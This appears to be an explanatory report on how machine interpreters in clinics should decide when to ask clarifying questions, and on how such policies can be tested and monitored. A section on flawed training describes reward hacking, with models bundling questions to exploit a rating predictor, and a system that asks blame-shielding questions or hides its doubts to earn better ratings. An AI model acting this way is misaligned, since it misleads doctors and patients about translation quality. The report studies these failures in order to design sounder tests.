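If training rewards something other than understanding, it can make a system worse at deciding when to ask a question. Developers often train language models on the judgements of people who compare two replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this discourages questions, because a complete answer that assumes too much can look better than a question that hasn't led to an answer yet. They trained three models to ask questions, then trained them further with a program that predicts such judgements. One model's answers got slightly worse, falling from 31.5 to 30.9 out of 100. Scoring its questions by the later turns of the conversation instead raised the figure to 36.5. Someone rating an interpreter would likewise tend to prefer "He was dizzy" to a pause for a question, unless the rater could see that the mother meant "nauseous".

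A system can also learn to exploit a program that predicts ratings. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained over several turns kept getting higher predicted ratings while their performance on a separate test got worse. Their habits included asking several questions at once and turning questions into lists of options. The reward in the Boston example has a similar loophole because it penalizes each interruption regardless of length. A system could put all three of its questions into one long interruption and be penalized only once.

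Another problem is that simulated people tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in a test of customer service software. Compared with these people, 31 language models playing the customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely showed realistic frustration. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2 percent of simulated users' turns but only 19.9 percent of real users' turns. An interpreter that practised with simulated people would learn that questions nearly always get clear answers and annoy nobody, so it would ask too many.

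Training a model with impatient simulated users may not be enough. M R and colleagues trained one model with simulated users who could stop answering at any time and another with patient ones. With impatient simulated users, the first model did no better than the second. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulated user on real conversations, which is more promising. For interpreting, developers could also make the simulated mother misunderstand a question, agree to the wrong option because she is nervous, or give a reply that the speech recogniser gets wrong.

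A badly designed reward could also teach a system to ask questions that protect it from blame. Suppose developers don't count an error against the system if the speaker has confirmed the word. The system could then ask "Did you say *mareado*?", get a truthful yes and say "dizzy" without risking a penalty, even though the question didn't settle what the speaker meant by the word. A reward for asking can produce useless questions. For example, when Li and colleagues kept such a reward but stopped scoring what the questions achieved, their smaller model asked about as often as before, but its answers after asking were almost all wrong. The safest remedy is to score whether the doctor understands the speaker correctly, even when the speaker has confirmed the word.

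If developers reward the system for satisfied users, it could instead learn to hide its doubts. Skantze's experiment suggests that people may mind admitted failures more than hidden ones, so doctors and patients might give their best ratings to an interpreter that never admits a doubt. Developers can use ratings to measure how annoying the interruptions were, but to learn whether it was safe to stay silent, they have to compare the translations with what the speakers meant.

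## How can an interruption policy be tested?

Developers usually score a translation system by comparing its output with a reference, a correct translation that a person wrote beforehand. The best-known score, BLEU, counts how many words and short runs of words the two share. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) traces such scores to US defence research, where developers wanted a quick way to see whether a change had improved their system. The scores can serve that purpose, but even a well-placed question scores badly because it doesn't match the reference.

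Suppose Raul's mother means that he felt nauseous, and the reference translation is "He was nauseous last week but had no fever." An interpreter that guesses "He was dizzy last week but had no fever" matches eight of the nine words. One that says "One moment, the interpreter is checking a word" matches none. Scoring by matching words therefore gives the better score to the interpreter that misled the doctor.

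Newer scores, such as those from quality estimation, allow for synonyms, but they are still designed to grade translations, not questions from the interpreter. They also miss many failures in conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) compared four of these scores with checklists of about 16 yes-or-no requirements per line of dialogue, covering meaning, tone and politeness. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations in the top quarter by a given score, 10 to 12 percent met no more than 60 percent of the requirements. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62 to 70 percent met at least 90 percent. Many of these failures were in tone and would not endanger a patient, but they show that a high score does not guarantee a translation that works in conversation.

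Asking listeners what they understood works better than scoring the translation. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded requests, which a system translated into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered up to ten questions about each translation, and a bilingual person marked the answers and rated the translation's overall quality. The English speakers saw both results, then rated how usable the translation was. Their ratings correlated at 0.63 with the share of correct answers, 0.56 with the quality rating and 0.49 with the best automatic score. Comprehension questions also suit tests of interruption policies because testers can mark the answers in the same way whether the interpreter guessed, hedged or asked.

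### What current tests measure

Researchers have begun to test whether full-duplex voice models interrupt at the right time. *DuplexAct* contains 4,691 test cases covering eight actions, such as waiting through a pause, stopping when someone objects, and interrupting. It scores each action first on whether the model acted at the right moment, then on whether what it did next served the action's purpose.

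In the interruption cases, a person is either struggling with a decision or about to do something dangerous, such as texting while driving. A model passes the first stage if it starts speaking at least a second before the person finishes. It passes the second if it then gives the help needed or explains the danger. The last column of the table is the product of the two rates, which is the share of all cases in which a model did both.

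| Model | Broke in | Of those, said something useful | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 67.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 36.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | 25.5% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 9.8% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| FLM-Audio | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 2.2% | 66.7% | 1.5% |
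| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 1.8% | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| Grok Voice | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |

Moshi interrupted most often and never said anything useful. It typically interrupted about four seconds before the person had given any reason to, and the other models that interrupted were also typically early. The first column therefore partly measures how talkative a model is.

*DuplexAct* treats signalling uncertainty as a form of brief feedback, such as saying "hmm?" while the other person keeps talking. Thirteen of the 14 models tested did this in at most 2 percent of relevant cases. The exception was Raon-SpeechChat, which its developers had trained specifically to give brief feedback, and its average score implies a rate of about 19 percent. An interpreter would need to do more, since "hmm?" doesn't tell the speaker which word is in doubt.

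The two-stage scoring is worth copying. An interpreter that stops Raul's mother at a good moment and asks "Did you say *mareado*?" would pass the first stage but fail the second. A test of interpreters also needs a third stage that checks whether the mother's answer reaches the doctor correctly.

Another test, *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examines whether voice models follow instructions about when to speak. The researchers gave six systems 912 cases, reusing some conversations with different instructions. One instruction was to interrupt if the speaker contradicted something they had said earlier, and another was to listen in silence. The best system, Google's Gemini Live, followed 64.4 percent of all instructions but only 5.8 percent of those to interrupt. Across the six systems, the rate for instructions to interrupt ranged from 1.7 to 11.7 percent. The researchers also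 ran the cases without instructions, and found that being told to interrupt made a statistically significant difference for only one system. People who heard the conversations and the instructions chose the right action in 89.6 percent of cases overall.

A hospital therefore can't assume that a voice model will follow a written instruction to interrupt. But some of the failures would matter less for an interpreter. Tang and colleagues found that models often said something appropriate but waited until the person had finished, and in consecutive interpreting the end of the turn is usually the best time to ask.

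In both tests, the model talks with one person. Nobody is waiting for a translation, and there is none to get wrong. A high score would show that a model can interrupt with something useful, but not that it can tell when a translation is in doubt.

### Two people and a machine

A test of an interruption policy needs two people who share no language, talking through the machine interpreter. Each person would get a card with a goal and facts to convey, but no script, so that they hesitate and rephrase as people normally do. The person playing Raul's mother might have to explain his symptoms, family history and a drug he takes, and the doctor would have to decide what to do next.

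Most of what the speakers say should be easy to translate, with perhaps three planted problems in every 60 utterances. The test can then measure how often the system interrupts when nothing is wrong, which BBN's and SRI's early trials could not.

Testers should plant problems in the speech, not in the finished translation. They could play the sound of a trolley over a number, put an unfamiliar drug on the card, or ask the mother to use the word *mareado*. If they changed "fifteen" to "fifty" after the system had translated it, the system's confidence scores would not reflect the error, so no policy based on those scores could catch it. Such changes are still useful for measuring what people notice by themselves.

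A test should include conversations for each meaning of an ambiguous word. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), an earlier test that included translation, did this by pairing each clarifying question with a separate answer for every meaning the speaker might have intended. Here, the mother's card would say "dizzy" in some conversations and "nauseous" in others. An even split gives testers enough examples of both, but they should then weight the results to match how often each meaning occurs in real clinics.

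The test also needs harmless difficulties, such as a noise that covers only the filler word "well". A good policy should ignore that noise but ask about one that covers a dose. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) tested quality estimators in a similar way, with some changes that altered a translation's meaning, such as removing a "not", and others that preserved it. A good estimator should lower its score more for the changes that alter meaning.

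Before the first conversation, clinicians and people who speak for patients should decide how much each fact matters and what counts as a material error, meaning one that would change what a party understands, decides or does. If the developers decided this afterwards, they could dismiss the errors their system missed as unimportant.

Simulated users are good enough for early tests. Haznitrama and Oh had language models play both users, and found that replaying fixed transcripts gave nearly the same scores as live simulated conversations, for much less money. But simulated users are more cooperative than real ones, and a language model can make mistakes when marking the results. When Haznitrama and Oh reversed the wording of their requirements, so that the right answer changed from yes to no, one model's accuracy as a judge fell from 96.6 to 38.6 percent. The final test should use real people,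 with bilingual reviewers who don't know which policy they are marking.

### What to measure

The table lists five measures. None is enough alone, because a policy can do well on one by doing badly on another.

| Measure | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Material errors that pass | Errors that nobody had corrected by the time the listener acted on them, weighted by how much each fact matters |
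| Needless interruptions | Questions and spoken warnings about renderings that were right, for every 100 right renderings |
| Questions that resolve the doubt | The share of questions about real problems that led to a correct rendering, and the number of questions that spoiled a correct one |
| Added time | The length of each interruption, including any announcement, and how long each person waited |
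| Understanding | The facts that each person got right afterwards, knew were in doubt, or got wrong |

A question about *mareado* counts as needless if the mother meant "dizzy" and the system would have said "dizzy" anyway. The question may still have been sensible, since the system had no way to determine which meaning she intended. Testers should report these cases separately from questions about clear words.

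Many clarifying questions may fail to get a useful answer. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a language model judged 141 exchanges in which a spoken system asked for clarification, based on whether the question sounded natural and obtained the missing information. It rated about 40 percent as mixed or poor. Most of the poor ones occurred when the speech recogniser had left out a word, so the system had to ask about something it had never transcribed.

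To measure understanding, the testers would question the two people separately, in their own languages, as soon as the conversation ended. The doctor would say what the symptom was, how certain it was, and which examination should come next. The mother would say what dose Raul should take and when to bring him back. These questions would reveal a vague rendering such as "unwell", which contains no false statement but leaves the doctor unable to name the symptom.

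The test has to be large to estimate how often rare errors occur. Suppose an interpreter conveys 300 doses without a mistake. A system that got 1 dose in 100 wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing that well (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result only just rules out an error rate of 1 percent.

Testers should also report every measure separately for each language, direction and accent. In the study by Haznitrama and Oh, Bengali was easy to translate into but the hardest of four languages to translate from, and Arabic was the reverse. A single figure for a language pair could hide that the doctor understands the patient much less well than the patient understands the doctor.

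Accents can have equally uneven effects. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from three companies by having simulated customers phone them with 278 requests, such as exchanging an order. A request counted as successful if the database was correct at the end. Success rates were 31 to 51 percent with clear American speech, and 26 to 38 percent with varied accents, noise and interruptions. When each difficulty was added separately, accents did the most damage overall. They cut the performance of xAI's system by 38 percent but barely affected Google's.

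In the Portuguese study, 66 percent of ratings from white American speakers were at least 4 out of 5, compared with 49 percent from Black Americans and 43 percent from Hindi speakers. Attanasio and colleagues found no significant effect of language group alone after adjusting for other factors, but the bilingual checkers rated translations of the white Americans' speech about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale than translations of the Hindi speakers' speech. An interruption policy could add to such gaps by missing one group's errors and questioning another group constantly. The average across groups would look acceptable if the two problems offset each other.

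### What to compare it with

If people understand each other well through a machine interpreter that asks questions, something other than the questions may be responsible. Each comparison below rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same machine, never asking | The conversation would have gone just as well without questions |
| The two people's own repairs | They would have corrected the same errors themselves |
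| Asking at random, equally often | Any pause would have helped, whatever the question was about |
| Confirming everything | A simple rule would have been as safe and no more disruptive |
| A professional interpreter | The planted problems were too easy or too hard to show anything |

In the conversations where the machine never asks, the testers can measure how many errors people correct on their own. They would count the errors in its first translations and how many remained at the end. In a stricter version, they would also teach both people to take short turns and repeat important facts back. That training takes little effort, so an interruption policy is hardly worth building unless it works better than the training.

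A test should include questions about randomly chosen words as a control, because a question can help by accident, as BBN's questions apparently did when speakers had left a sentence unfinished. Frequent pauses might also make people speak more slowly and clearly. The random questions should therefore match the policy's questions in number, length and wording, and differ only in which words they ask about.

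A selective policy can be tested against one that confirms everything, which is slow but hard to beat on safety. The selective policy should let through almost as few material errors while interrupting far less often. For doses, it might be no better than always confirming.

Testing a professional interpreter on the same conversations shows what performance is possible. If the interpreter never has to ask about the planted problems, they may be too easy for a person who can see the speakers. If the interpreter also fails, a machine could not reasonably be expected to do better. A machine that does worse than the interpreter may still be useful where no interpreter is available, but the hospital would know how much worse it performs.

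Each pair of people should try several policies on different scenarios, in varying order, because people get better with practice. The testers should label the difficult scenarios in advance, instead of picking them by their scores as BBN did in 2015.

### How a bad policy can look good

A policy can score very well if the interpreter asks only about easy words. Suppose 1,000 utterances contain 30 errors in small talk and 10 wrong doses. As in the earlier calculations, an error is a loss of 2 units in small talk and 100 in a dose, and each interruption is a loss of 1. Under the first policy in the table, the interpreter asks only about the 30 errors in small talk and fixes 29. Under the second, it asks 40 questions about doses, 32 of them needless, and fixes 8 of the 10 wrong doses.

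| | Asks about small talk | Asks about doses | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Questions that fixed an error | 29 (97%) | 8 (20%) | – |
| Errors left | 11 | 32 | 40 |
| Total loss | 1,032 | 300 | 1,060 |

The policy that asks about small talk asks fewer needless questions, has a much higher success rate and leaves about a third as many errors. But only the weighted loss shows that it leaves every wrong dose in place and is barely better than never asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) makes a similar point about chat models, where most tests have judged one clarifying question at a time. It scores the whole policy instead, including the decision not to ask.

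Developers can also fit a system to the test. If they know that *mareado* is in it, they can add it to a list of words to check and leave out hundreds of others. The testers should keep some words secret and replace them regularly. They should also require developers to fix all thresholds before the test, since anyone who tries 50 settings on the same conversations will find one that looks good by chance.

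Fantinuoli suggests counting repairs as one measure of quality, but a low count can also be misleading. A conversation with few repairs may have had few errors or many that nobody noticed, as in the Kansas traffic stop, where the count would have been zero.

### Monitoring in use

Once a hospital starts using the system, nobody in the room knows the right translation. The system can still record how often it asks, how long each exchange takes, how often people ignore its questions and how often they call for a human interpreter. A sudden rise in questions to speakers of one language would be a good reason to investigate. The hospital can use these records to judge how disruptive the policy is, but it can learn little from them about the errors the system fails to flag.

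To find errors the system didn't flag, a hospital needs permission to keep some recordings and bilingual reviewers to check both flagged and unflagged passages. Suppose the system handles 10,000 utterances and flags 300, and the reviewers find real errors in 90 of those, so 70 percent of the flags were false alarms. They then check 500 of the 9,700 unflagged utterances, chosen at random, and find 5 errors. That suggests the system missed about 97 errors and flagged roughly half of all errors. Because the estimate rests on only 5 errors, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230, so the reviewers would need to check more utterances, starting with those about doses and allergies.

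Software can help reviewers choose which passages to check. *AskQE* (2025) scores translations using question-and-answer checks like those Ki and colleagues tested, and the scores were consistently lower for planted critical errors than for minor ones. Reviewers could start with the lowest-scoring passages, as long as they also checked a random sample. A program that relies on the system's own transcript will miss speech recognition errors.

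The hospital could also phone some patients the next day, with a professional interpreter, and ask what they understood about their treatment. This would catch errors that matter to patients while there may still be time to correct them.

Satisfaction surveys are less reliable. In the Portuguese study, speakers first rated the translations without knowing how well they had worked. When they learned the results, Hindi speakers lowered their average rating from 3.76 to 3.35 out of 5, and the other groups lowered theirs by about half as much. In a hospital, patients and doctors would seldom learn the results. The wording of a survey also matters. Downie and Moorkens describe a 2011 study by Eraslan in which people wanted an uninvolved interpreter when asked about interpreting in general, but wanted one who would explain cultural terms and clear up misunderstandings when asked about the event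 they were attending. A hospital should therefore ask about particular interruptions in a particular consultation rather than whether people like being interrupted.

Before changing the policy, the hospital can run the new version silently alongside the old one and record when it would have interrupted with a question. Reviewers can then estimate how many errors it would have flagged and how many needless questions it would have added. A silent run can't show how people would have answered, so the hospital would still need a small trial with real questions. The hospital should repeat these checks whenever the developer updates the translation model, since an update can change the share of false alarms.
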